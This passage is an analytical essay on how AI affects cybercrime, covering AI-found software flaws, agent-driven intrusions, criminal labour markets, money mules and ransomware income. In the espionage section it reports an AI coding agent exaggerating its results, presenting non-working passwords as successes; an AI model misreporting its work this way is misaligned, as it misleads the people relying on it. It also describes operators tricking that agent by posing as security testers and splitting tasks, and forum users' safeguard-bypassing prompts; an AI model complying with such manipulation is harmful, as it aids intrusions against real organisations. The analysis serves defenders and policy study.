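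Companies then applied such models to software in daily use. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep, an agent it built to look for flaws, had found one in a very common database program. Google said attackers already knew about the flaw and seemed ready to use it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic delayed the model's general release. According to a Fortune newsletter quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, the company feared attackers would exploit flaws before anyone fixed them, and gave limited access so that old flaws could be repaired first.

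By October 2026, a publicly available model was enough for some of the hardest work. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW used one to build a working chain of three flaws in the Chrome browser in six days. The article values the chain at $250,000, and Google has fixed all three flaws. XBOW's staff are specialists, so this is evidence of how much faster experts can work with such a model, but only weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

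AI may also find different kinds of flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) argues that traditional tools are good at finding crashes, while language models can infer what developers intended and notice where the code contradicts itself. In Google's data, half of the flaws that AI had probably found would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. But Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that the analysts themselves attribute this difference to researchers mostly pointing AI at sensitive software.

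### Attacks with flaws that AI found

Confirmed cases of attackers using AI to find zero-days are recent and few. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first criminal zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. Several established criminals were planning to use it in a mass attack on a popular tool for managing computers. Google inferred AI's role partly from the style of the code, which was full of textbook explanations and included an invented severity score. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, which may have stopped the attack.

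The case suggests that AI supplied only some of what the criminals needed. The exploit defeated a second login check, but the attacker still needed a valid password. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with its use. The criminals were also experienced. The Next Web quotes Google as saying that they had "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation".

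A campaign that began in September 2026 involved much less human work. Amazon's threat analysts attribute it to an operator linked to China, Zorz (2026) reports in Help Net Security. The operator gave a group of AI agents a list of university computers in East Asia and a goal. The agents failed for nearly a full day, then found an unknown flaw in an open-source program for medical images and used it to get in. The operator stepped in for only one session. Amazon's account is good evidence that agents can find and use an unknown flaw almost unaided, although a specialist medical program has probably had far less scrutiny than a phone or browser.

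Around the same time, an AI agent used two zero-days to break into DIVD, a Dutch volunteer organisation that warns others about software flaws. Paganini (2026), in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*, reports that the agent gained full control of a system within seconds, stole data and moved on to other services. That speed matters even if a person found the flaws, because defenders have no time to respond during the attack.

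State groups also use AI for the more routine parts of the work. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one North Korean group send thousands of repetitive requests to an AI model to analyse known flaws and check exploits. Google says this would have been impractical without AI. Such tasks take up much of a specialist's time, so AI may help a large agency more than the headline cases suggest.

### Many more flaws, somewhat more attacks

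AI has made flaws easier to find, so we can apply the second of the four diagnostic tests, which is whether attacks increased when the supply of known flaws did. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers' use of zero-days rose less, by roughly two fifths, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month over that period.

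The comparison is imperfect because most disclosures come from people who want the flaws fixed, and nobody can count the flaws that attackers have found and kept secret. The monthly average also obscures a jump in August. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports 22 zero-days for that month, which implies that the previous seven months averaged nine or ten. An increase that large is unlikely to be chance if attackers use each flaw independently, but a single campaign can use several. If later months stay near 22, the case that skill had been limiting zero-day attacks will be much stronger.

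Attackers' use of already public flaws grew faster than their use of zero-days. Google counted 141 exploited flaws of all kinds in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025. If these totals include zero-days, the rounded figures imply that use of already public flaws rose from between two and three a month to between six and seven. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, quotes Google's analysts as concluding that the growth came from fast use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They think attackers may find it easier to have AI work out what a published fix repaired than to search for a new flaw. This still saves skilled labour, but the maker has already fixed the flaw, so attackers have to act before victims install the fix.

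### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Such a race began on 21 October 2026, when the developers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would be ready before website owners could install the fixes.

The feared wave of attacks did not come in the first days. Website owners may have installed the fixes quickly enough, or attackers may have broken in quietly and waited. Some would-be attackers probably had exploits that did not work. Markovic quotes Google's analysts on a flood of AI-written exploits "that are claimed to work but don't", which also waste defenders' time.

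### Does cheap flaw-finding favour attack or defence?

Optimists argue that defenders gain the same labour and can put it to better use. A software maker has the full source code and can search it before release, when an attacker has nothing to search. One fix can protect every user. AI developers can also give defenders early access to their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Careful security work already seems to have made some software harder to attack. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the zero-days used in 2025, a historic low. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that better defences are working, although they suspect that attackers have also become harder to observe.

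The usual reply is that finding a flaw is now much faster than removing it. Somebody has to confirm the report, write a fix and test that it breaks nothing else, and then every user has to install it. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws it had found. Many of those reports were new, so the figure was bound to rise, but it gives an idea of the backlog. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw. After one AI-found flaw in remote-access software became public in early 2026, Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days and five more groups within seven.

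A formula from queueing theory, known as Little's law, helps to show what defenders need:

S = r × t

The average number of flaws that are public but not yet fixed on a typical user's machines settles at the number disclosed each month multiplied by the average number of months before users install the fix. If that delay is two months, the total would settle at about 10,000 at January's rate of disclosure and more than 21,000 at August's. To bring it back to the January level, users would have to install fixes in about four weeks on average. Most of these flaws are harmless in practice, but the same relation holds for the dangerous ones. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, defenders have to halve the delay to keep the number of unfixed flaws the same.

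Whether r eventually falls depends partly on whether software makers can remove old flaws faster than they add new ones. New software is a large source of new flaws. Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, and more than 1,500 became known in 2026.

The argument also depends on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If they rarely do, a defender can fix hundreds without fixing any of the few that an attacker knows. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders would discover only about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of zero-days in a year, and that a typical one remained usable for nearly seven years. Those figures predate modern AI. Two sides that run similar models on the same code should find the same flaws more often, which would make each fix more useful and shorten the time that secret exploits stay usable. In one example of such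 overlap, Big Sleep found a flaw that attackers already knew about.

On present evidence, whether AI flaw-finding favours attackers or defenders probably depends on the type of software. Large companies with automatic updates can search their own products and deliver a fix to most users within days, so easier flaw-finding should in time favour them. With an old router that has no update system, or a program maintained by two volunteers, attackers can find flaws faster but defenders can't fix them any faster. The transition is also risky for everyone, because AI is finding decades of accumulated flaws within a few years.

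### What runs short once flaws are cheap

An attacker with plenty of flaws can use each one for only a limited time. Flaws that are already public stop working on victims who install the fix. A secret flaw stays useful for as long as the attacker goes unnoticed, because a victim who spots the intrusion can tell the software's maker, whose fix will make the exploit useless against other targets too, once they install it.

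Current AI agents are not good at avoiding detection. According to Markovic, Google's analysts say the attack systems they have seen "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. The agents in the university campaign made more than 30,000 failed guesses at usernames and passwords before they found their zero-day. Amazon learned of the operation because its operator had left the control system open to the internet without a password. A criminal who wants to hit thousands of companies in one weekend may accept being detected, because the attack will become public anyway, but a spy who hopes to read a ministry's messages for years has to stay hidden. Google expects the tools to become stealthier, so this limit may weaken.

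Attackers also need a use for the access. Attackers had used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. Many of the rest are minor or affect software that few people run, but even a serious flaw is worth little to someone with no plan for the computers it gives access to. Spyware vendors have customers and intelligence agencies have lists of people to watch, but a gang has to find something on each network that it can sell or hold to ransom. For most gangs, cheaper zero-days therefore add to an already large supply of ways to break in.

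## Breaking into computer networks

Gangs rarely used unknown flaws because they had easier ways in. Organisations put off installing fixes, people use the same password on several sites, and old, forgotten servers stay connected to the internet. Collier and Clayton cite a British government estimate from 2011 that at least 80 per cent of successful attacks used weaknesses that simple good practice would have removed. Writing in 2022, they saw little evidence of overall change.

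One example is the theft of customer details from TalkTalk, a British internet provider, in 2015. The company told customers that the criminals were "very smart" and their attacks increasingly sophisticated. But several of the intruders were teenagers, using a type of attack that had existed since before they were born. The regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000 for failing to take the most basic precautions.

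### Where the skill is

Collier and Clayton sort the people involved by the technical skill their work requires. The top group discovers new kinds of attack. It is very small, and nearly all its members work for universities, security companies or intelligence agencies. The next group is skilled intruders, who need a good deal of tacit knowledge but mostly work through a list of known exploits. Even state groups mostly work this way, and Collier and Clayton think their main strength is that they keep trying until a defender slips up.

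Toolmakers package known exploits so that others can use them. Their customers include many criminal entrepreneurs, who cause most of the direct, serious harm and rarely know much about technology. They need a workable scheme, some marketing and a willingness to experiment. The least skilled are beginners, who can just about follow a guide.

If this picture is right, expert labour does not limit the number of ordinary break-ins, because most of the people responsible use little of it themselves. Persistence, by contrast, takes hours of work, which a group can run short of even when it has all the knowledge it needs.

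### Cybercrime-as-a-service

Criminals with few skills can break into networks because they can buy or rent what they need, an arrangement known as cybercrime-as-a-service. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe how it developed. In the 1980s a small number of fairly skilled enthusiasts built their own tools. During the 1990s larger communities formed around them, and newcomers began by using tools they barely understood. Some of these tools were so awkward that sellers could also charge for helping customers run them. Eventually the sellers found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and sell the result.

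Collier, Clayton and colleagues distinguish three forms of this business in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*. Some providers run large technical systems, such as networks of hijacked computers, and rent them out. Others set up and maintain hard-to-use malicious software for their customers. A third group offers general support, including web hosting, forums where criminals can meet, and escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer is satisfied. A ransomware service can do nearly everything for its customers except break in and collect and launder the ransom.

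Providing attack tools as a service spreads a small amount of skilled labour over many crimes. If a programmer spends 1,000 hours on a tool and customers use it in 500 attacks, each attack takes two hours of expert work. In the formula H = min(L/a, M/b, …), the service makes a, the skilled hours per act, very small, so cybercrime can require skilled labour without being limited by its supply.

### What criminals could buy ready-made

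The best test of how much was for sale is *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018), which covers eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, including Silk Road and AlphaBay. Most of the trade was in drugs. Excluding drugs left about 44,000 listings, which the researchers sorted with a program trained on hand-labelled examples. They estimated sales from customer reviews, since only buyers could leave one.

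Van Wegberg and colleagues start from the business decision of whether to make something or buy it. A part that is the same whoever sells it suits an anonymous market, where buyer and seller may deal only once. A part that is made for one customer or needs continuing cooperation is more likely to come from inside the gang or from a trusted partner. To see where buying worked, the researchers listed the parts that known criminal businesses require and checked which were on sale.

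| Part of the business | Listings | Estimated sales | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out, mainly stolen card details | 12,125 | $7,864,000 | $15 |
| Websites, private connections and hijacked servers | 664 | $286,000 | $9 |
| Email lists and spam | 550 | $97,000 | $7 |
| Malicious software | 310 | $58,000 | $5 |
| Networks of hijacked computers | 125 | $47,000 | $15 |
| Exploits | 115 | $18,000 | $5 |
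| Customer service for victims | None found | – | – |

Cash-out, which means turning stolen data or access into money, accounted for about 93 per cent of sales to other criminals. The exploits were mostly common ones for office software and browsers, and a typical listing cost about as much as a sandwich. The low price suggests that basic technical tools were not scarce.

Van Wegberg and colleagues are more cautious, and infer that some essential parts of a ransomware business remained hard to buy. The market in criminal parts was worth about $2 million in 2016, while the FBI's figure for ransomware that year was over $1 billion. They argue that if anyone could assemble a ransomware business from parts, such profits should have attracted many newcomers and the trade in parts should have grown quickly, but it grew only modestly. They suggest that customer service may have been one of the parts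 that was hard to buy, since inexperienced victims need guidance before they can pay.

That inference is reasonable, but the sales figures are weak evidence of how large the shortage was, because a $5 program that a thousand people copy produces hardly any revenue. The study also leaves out subscription services, schemes that pay partners a share of the proceeds, and invitation-only markets, where a ransomware gang would be more likely to shop. It does show that buying tools was much easier than buying a working business.

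### Dull work and the people who do it

Much of the missing work was maintenance. Collier and colleagues used interviews, forum posts and chat channels to study the people who keep criminal services running. Those running a service that rents out hijacked computers have to look after servers, advertise, answer complaints and launder the profits. Customers notice this work only when it stops. Collier and colleagues argue that boredom, which criminologists have often used to explain why people hack, can also drive people out of cybercrime once it becomes a tedious job.

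The skill that would help here is automating administrative work, not finding zero-days. According to Collier and Clayton, administrators often try things at random until something works, without learning why, and few can automate even routine tasks. The few who can have a huge advantage, and they often rent out their systems and turn less able rivals into affiliates. Hughes and colleagues also identify automating administration, customer management and cashing out as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses.

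AI could add substantially to cybercrime even though experts were never the main shortage, because current systems are good at automating routine work. An AI agent that checks servers all night and repairs them when they fail could add more to a criminal service than one that discovers a new kind of attack. However, some of the routine work also requires bank accounts or trustworthy partners, which an agent cannot supply by working longer.

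### What gangs pay for labour

Criminal job adverts allow a rough version of the price test. The security company Kaspersky counted about 200,000 employment-related adverts on 155 dark-web forums between January 2020 and June 2022. Programmers accounted for 61 per cent of the demand, people to carry out attacks for 16 per cent and designers for 10 per cent. Median pay across jobs ranged from about $1,300 to $4,000 a month and was highest for reverse engineers, who take finished programs apart to work out what they do. One advert offered a programmer $20,000 a month.

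A later Kaspersky study covered 2,225 vacancies and CVs posted between January 2023 and June 2025. CVs outnumbered vacancies by 55 to 45. Reverse engineers averaged more than $5,000 a month, people who break into systems about $4,000 and programmers about $2,000. The gap in pay suggests that the better-paid skills were scarcer, but none of these averages is high enough to suggest that gangs were desperate for staff. $5,000 a month is $60,000 a year, an eighth of the salary that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed for Google's security experts.

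Leaked records from the Conti ransomware gang give a similar impression. In early 2022, after the gang declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, somebody published tens of thousands of its internal messages. They described an organisation with salaried staff, managers and a recruitment department. The journalist Brian Krebs went through the messages and reported on his site, Krebs on Security, that most of the staff earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month and that turnover and burnout were high among junior employees, so the gang had to recruit constantly.

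If Conti had 100 employees on $2,000 a month, its payroll would have been $2.4 million a year, little more than 1 per cent of the roughly $180 million that the analysis company Chainalysis estimates it took from victims in 2021. The real share was higher, because this leaves out bonuses and partners who worked for a cut. Even so, Conti could have paid ordinary programmers far more if hiring more of them would have brought in many more ransoms. Its low wages and constant recruitment fit a business that could find enough staff but had trouble keeping them at dull work.

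The wage test is an imperfect measure of how scarce skilled labour is. An advertised offer may have had no takers, and some adverts are scams or police traps. The best intruders probably find work through people they know. A salary that looks poor in London may be attractive in a small Russian city. Most importantly, low wages show only that labour was cheap for gangs able to hire. A lone offender or a gang afraid of informers may not have been able to hire anyone at those wages.

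### AI on criminal forums, 2022 to 2025

Hughes and colleagues looked for the effects of AI in criminals' conversations, using CrimeBB, a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched for AI-related terms, up to 10 December 2025, and found 808,526 threads. They kept the 97,895 that began in or after November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released.

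They used a program to group the collection's threads by topic so they could follow changes in interest over time. Two researchers also examined 3,203 threads in detail: 300 chosen at random across forums and dates, another 300 spread across the program's topics, and 2,603 that a small AI model had picked out as relevant to AI-assisted programming. One of the researchers then read more than 20,000 further discussions.

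The third sample was misleading by itself. About four fifths of the threads the model selected were relevant, but they greatly overstated how much forum users talked about AI programming. The random samples showed that other uses were far more common. The topic groups also had gaps, because the program failed to place 43.7 per cent of threads from a set of boards known to be about AI. The findings therefore depend mostly on the close reading.

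Hughes and colleagues considered two possible futures. In the more dramatic one, a single person could buy a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that automated most of what a criminal service does. In the milder one, which they call "vibercrime", coding assistants would let more beginners in and save skilled people some time, but the business would stay much the same. They concluded that even the milder version might overstate the changes up to the end of 2025.

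People who could already program found AI useful for ordinary tasks, such as correcting errors or writing short scripts, and many of their success stories came from lawful jobs and hobbies. Beginners got much less from it because they did not know what to ask for, could not tell when the answer was wrong, and usually had a ready-made script that worked better. When one user posted a guide to disguising malicious software with AI, another replied that a security analyst would be done with such work in an hour. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new flaw.

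Chatbots advertised for criminal use attracted much excitement but few reports of success. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get similar results elsewhere. Users also tried to write prompts that would bypass the safeguards on mainstream models, but by late 2024 they were complaining that such prompts were hard to find and stopped working within days or weeks. Models that people could download and run themselves avoided this problem but were slower and generally much worse. Hughes and colleagues took this as evidence that safeguards were useful even though determined users could get round them.

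They also doubt that a chatbot could replace the social side of becoming a criminal hacker. Newcomers to the forums wanted company and standing as well as instruction, and many users resented machine-written posts. AI did catch on in businesses that already relied on automation and earned very little per attempt, such as filling search results with junk pages. Forum users almost never discussed using agents to run servers or manage other criminal logistics.

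The study provides strong evidence about the people it covers, but little about states, organised gangs or invitation-only groups, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. It may also miss successful offenders who keep quiet and communities that have moved to chat apps. Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful new technique would have produced guides and products for sale, as earlier ones did. But they also report that users who asked for automated web-browsing bots were told to use the AI companies' own products. If a commercial product meets their needs, criminals have little reason to create a separate market, so the absence of one is weaker evidence that the technique isn't useful than it would have been for older tools.

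Hughes and colleagues also raise the possibility that if AI puts large numbers of programmers out of lawful work, some would turn to crime. In Becker's terms, their alternative wage, or what they could earn lawfully, would have fallen. This could increase the skill available to gangs even if no criminal used AI. Forum users became much more worried during 2025 about AI taking programming jobs.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

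In November 2025, while the forum study was still collecting posts, Anthropic gave a very different account. It reported that in mid-September it had detected a group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It judged with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. The operators told the model that it was helping a security company test defences, and split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

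This is the case mentioned earlier, in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. By Anthropic's account, people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, while the AI sent thousands of requests, often several a second. The intruders succeeded in a small number of cases. The model exaggerated its results, sometimes presenting passwords that did not work or "secret" information that was already public, so people had to check its output.

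The campaign relied mostly on freely available tools. Hughes and colleagues describe it as automation for scale rather than innovation, and mention a rebuttal that stressed its high failure rate. Those criticisms are fair, but a high failure rate matters less when each attempt takes little effort. If an agent fails at 27 of 30 organisations, its operators have still broken into three, and they may have spent very little of their own time on the other 27.

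The case is good evidence that a capable group could hand most of the labour to AI by late 2025, but weak evidence of what beginners could do, because the operators already knew how to organise an espionage campaign. The account also comes from Anthropic, whose own product was misused, and outsiders could not examine most of its records.

### The rise since September 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had been affected. The attackers were using software, designed for authorised security tests, that lets AI agents run a series of hacking tools.

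The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". A typical attacker could also already get the tools the agents used, but the agents changed how much work an attacker could do with them. They worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and cost little to run in large numbers. The NCSC attributed the low cost largely to the wide availability of the software, cheap and capable open models, and illegal resale of access to commercial models.

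Like the agents in the university campaign, these are noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be quieter. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network, which they or their agents could use later.

The published accounts give no count of these attacks, so "marked" could describe a rise from ten to fifty or from a thousand to two thousand. Some of the rise may be substitution, as established intruders use AI for work they used to do themselves. Noisy software is also easy to recognise, so AI-assisted attacks could seem more common relative to others than they are. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen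 exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers were using AI mainly on old weaknesses.

### Do these findings conflict?

The state-backed group behind the espionage campaign had trained operators, a list of targets and people who could check the agent's work. Most forum users had none of these. Timing cannot explain why the campaign looked so unlike the forums, because it took place within the period Hughes and colleagues studied. Both accounts fit the view that AI in 2025 mainly multiplied the output of people who were already skilled.

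The NCSC's findings probably reflect a change over time. In 2025 forum users found that the models they could run themselves were slow and poor. A year later the NCSC described open models as cheap and capable enough to contribute to a wave of attacks. Hughes and colleagues said beginners were unsuccessful because they did not know what to ask for. Ready-made software partly removes this obstacle by doing some of the planning that a novice could not do.

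It is much less clear whether beginners are now succeeding. Martin mentions an FBI warning that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the leading software of this kind, but we can't infer the users' skill from either category. In an earlier warning, the NCSC's technology chief attributed the growing danger to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. The obvious next step is to repeat the forum study with posts from 2026, because if novices have started to break into networks with agents, some of them will boast about it.

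AI models are still improving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise the UK AI Security Institute had built. The exercise had no deliberately planted flaw. The models' success suggests that expert skill will become easier to obtain too. However, the attacks the NCSC had seen since September needed mostly time and patience.

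### Organisations that nobody had time to attack

Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) that some organisations with terrible security may have escaped attack only because attackers lacked the time to get to them. They focus on "trailing-edge organisations", which depend on old software, employ too few security staff and are slow to install fixes. Some of these organisations may simply neglect security, while others may choose to save money on defence because they offer attackers little reward and expect to be left alone.

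The calculation depends on what an attack costs. An attacker who can choose freely will go ahead if

p × R > h × w + c

where p is the chance of success, R is the reward, h is the hours of work, w is the value of an hour and c covers other costs. Take a small firm with a 10 per cent chance of yielding $20,000, so that an attack is worth $2,000 on average. At $4,000 for a 160-hour month, an intruder's time costs $25 an hour. An attack that takes 100 hours costs $2,500 and is not worth making. If an agent reduces the human work to 10 hours, the cost falls to $250 plus the price of running the agent. The firm has become a sensible target without any change in its own security.

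Attackers' limited hours also protect firms that would be worth attacking, but this protection can disappear quickly if attacks take less time. Suppose that 1,000 equally weak firms face one gang with 1,000 working hours a month. If each attack takes 100 hours, the gang can try ten firms a month, and any particular firm has about an 11 per cent chance of being attacked during a year. If each attack takes 10 hours, the gang can try 100 firms a month, and that chance rises to about 72 per cent. This assumes that the gang picks firms at random and is limited only by its working hours.

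Murphy and Stone add that AI also shortens the time attackers need to exploit a newly published flaw, so a slow organisation that catches up with today's best defenders may still be too slow. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, has made a similar point about past neglect: "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The weaknesses that attackers have been using since September are what we would expect if this argument is right.

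Criminals have long used automatic programs to scan the whole internet for common flaws, and many small firms have suffered as a result. AI mostly saves time after the scan, when somebody has to examine a particular network, try several approaches and work out what is worth taking. Attackers' lack of time may have protected firms with unusual old systems most, because a standard script would not work on them and nobody wanted to spend a week writing a special one.

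The noise that AI agents make helps defenders only if somebody is watching, and a company with no security staff may not notice thousands of failed login attempts. However, the NCSC says that established good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Some of that practice, such as switching off a forgotten server, is no harder than it was before attackers' labour became cheap.

Criminals would also earn little from attacking many of these organisations. A parish council or a small workshop may have no data worth selling and little money for a ransom, and somebody would still have to negotiate with each one. Spies and vandals aren't after money, so losing this protection may matter most for water utilities, small suppliers to defence companies and other targets that are valuable for other reasons.

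## Turning stolen access into money

An intruder inside a bank account or a company's network earns nothing until money reaches them in a form that nobody can take back. That depends on banks, accomplices and often the victim's decision. If few thefts get past this step, more skilled break-ins will add little to criminals' income.

### Why stolen bank passwords were cheap

In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley argued that the bottleneck in online bank theft was the supply of money mules. They extended the argument in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012). They begin with Regulation E, a US rule that limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly. Most banks refund the full loss.

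That promise would ruin a bank if customers could easily send money away irreversibly and without trace. Anyone could move their savings to a second account they secretly controlled, blame a thief and collect a refund. Banks remain in business, so Florêncio and Herley infer that they don't allow such transfers. Banks can reverse transfers that need only a password. For those they can't reverse, like cash withdrawals or wires abroad, they require proof that the customer would find hard to deny, such as a signature at the counter or a card and PIN used in front of a camera. A thief who gets into an account with a stolen password therefore can't keep the money.

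Splitting a theft into small transfers does not help a thief much. Stealing $10,000 in transfers of $10 takes a thousand of them. The thief has an even chance of going unnoticed only if each transfer has less than about a 1 in 1,400 chance of being detected.

A money mule gets round the problem by accepting a transfer that the bank can reverse and sending on one that it can't. Many mules believe they have taken a job as a payment agent for a foreign firm. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and forwards $8,100. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the $9,000 and reclaims it from the mule, who has only $900 of it left. The victim loses nothing and the thief's $8,100 gain comes from the mule, who is the one really robbed. Many mules are too poor to repay, and then a bank bears the loss.

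Mules were scarcer than stolen passwords. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled a single transfer and were worth slightly less than $10,000 each to the gangs. Researchers who watched one network of hijacked computers for ten days counted 8,310 stolen bank passwords, or about 303,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, using all of that network's passwords would have required about 300,000 mules a year. Cisco estimated in 2010 that stolen logins might exceed mule capacity by 10,000 to one. With so large a surplus, doubling the number of stolen passwords would not have increased theft, and Florêncio and Herley conclude that a small drop would not have reduced it.

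The prices criminals charge for stolen logins fit this explanation. One seller asked $500 for logins to accounts holding $10 million, and the security company Symantec found accounts worth an estimated $5.3 billion on offer for $163 million, about 3 per cent of their value. Few thieves would sell at these prices if they could empty the accounts themselves.

These were asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published account in which anyone had observed a sale. Sellers in these markets also cheated constantly, and in an earlier paper the two researchers had attributed low prices to buyers' fear of fraud. That fear and a shortage of mules probably both lowered prices, so the discount can't measure how scarce mules were. Thieves' choice of targets is better evidence. In 2007, 40 per cent of phishing sites imitated PayPal, a service built for sending money to strangers. Less than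 1 per cent imitated any of four investment firms that managed far more money, including Fidelity, although Fidelity asked its online customers only for a username and password.

Krebs objected that the argument neglects small and medium-sized businesses, which Regulation E does not protect and which had lost large sums. jabenninghoff, in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, largely agrees, and adds that the 2012 paper cites thefts from businesses that banks managed to reverse but omits those they couldn't. In the paper's five cases, banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of $5 million, which may be well above the usual share. The objection also weakens the reasoning about refunds, because a bank that doesn't have to refund a business has less reason to make its transfers reversible. But jabenninghoff accepts that getting money out was difficult and that mules were critical to it,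 so the objection mainly changes the conclusion about who bears the loss.

More labour can increase the supply of mules to some extent, because somebody has to recruit and manage them. Florêncio and Herley suspect that this is harder than stealing passwords. A mule who receives too much at once may keep it, and moving the money through too quickly alerts the bank. AI can write the job adverts and answer applicants' questions, but it can't supply a real person's bank account or stop the bank from freezing it after the first complaint.

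### Cryptocurrency and professional launderers

Cryptocurrency payments are final, with no bank in the middle to reverse them. An extortionist can therefore demand payment directly from the victim and needs no mule to receive it. The change helps less with a stolen bank password, because the money starts inside the banking system and the thief still has to get it out. (Scammers avoid this difficulty by persuading victims to send the money themselves.)

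Criminals paid in cryptocurrency must make it spendable without being caught, and an industry now does this for them. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that criminals laundered $82 billion of it in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* reports that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the 2025 total. These networks advertise on the messaging app Telegram and use "guarantee" platforms that provide escrow. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that they used nearly 1,800 active wallets in 2025, up from a handful a few years earlier.

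Some of this growth may come from better tracing, but a general shortage of laundering capacity for extortion still seems unlikely. At $44 million a day, the Chinese-language networks could have processed all the ransoms that Chainalysis traced in 2025 in about 19 days. Gangs may, however, distrust these particular launderers or dislike their fees.

These launderers still use mule networks, along with informal brokers and gambling platforms, according to The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain*. But a criminal can now hire the whole service instead of recruiting the mules. For an extortion gang, getting the victim to pay is harder than laundering the money.

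### More victims but no more money

Ransomware attacks appear to have risen sharply in 2025, which provides a rough test of whether more attacks bring in more money. Gangs claimed 50 per cent more victims than in 2024, according to *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026). But traced payments fell by about 8 per cent, from $892 million to $820 million, and the share of victims who paid may have dropped to a record low of 28 per cent.

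On these figures, income per claimed victim fell by 39 per cent. The true fall is probably smaller, because Chainalysis keeps finding payments after it publishes. It first estimated $813 million for 2024 and later raised that figure. A similar revision would bring 2025 to about $900 million, which would leave gangs' total income flat and income per claimed victim down by a third.

The falling price of access to victims' networks also suggests that gangs had plenty of ways in. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention company, told Chainalysis that the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, partly because of automation and AI-assisted tools. Access brokers received about $14 million in traceable payments in 2025, while ransoms came to nearly 58 times as much. But access that gives control of a large company's network still sells for more, so that kind may be scarce.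 Chainalysis also found that ransom payments tended to rise in the 30 days after unusually large payments to brokers. Extra access may bring in extra money, or gangs may just buy more of it when they are planning more attacks.

The main weakness of the experiment is the count of victims, which comes from websites where gangs name organisations to pressure them. Some gangs repost old victims or copy other gangs' lists. Refusals to pay can also inflate the count. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 organisations a year and name only those that refuse to pay. If the share paying falls from 60 to 30 per cent, the number named rises from 400 to 700 with no extra attacks. Part of the 50 per cent rise may therefore be due to fewer victims paying. That would make the figures weaker evidence that extra attacks earn nothing, but they would still show how much gangs' income depends on victims' decisions.

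Other things changed during the year too. Police had broken up several large gangs, and some of the smaller gangs that replaced them used faulty software, so victims could unlock their files for free. More companies had working backups. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, victims had also learned that criminals often keep stolen data after payment and that those who pay are more likely to be attacked again.

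### Payments and attacks in 2026

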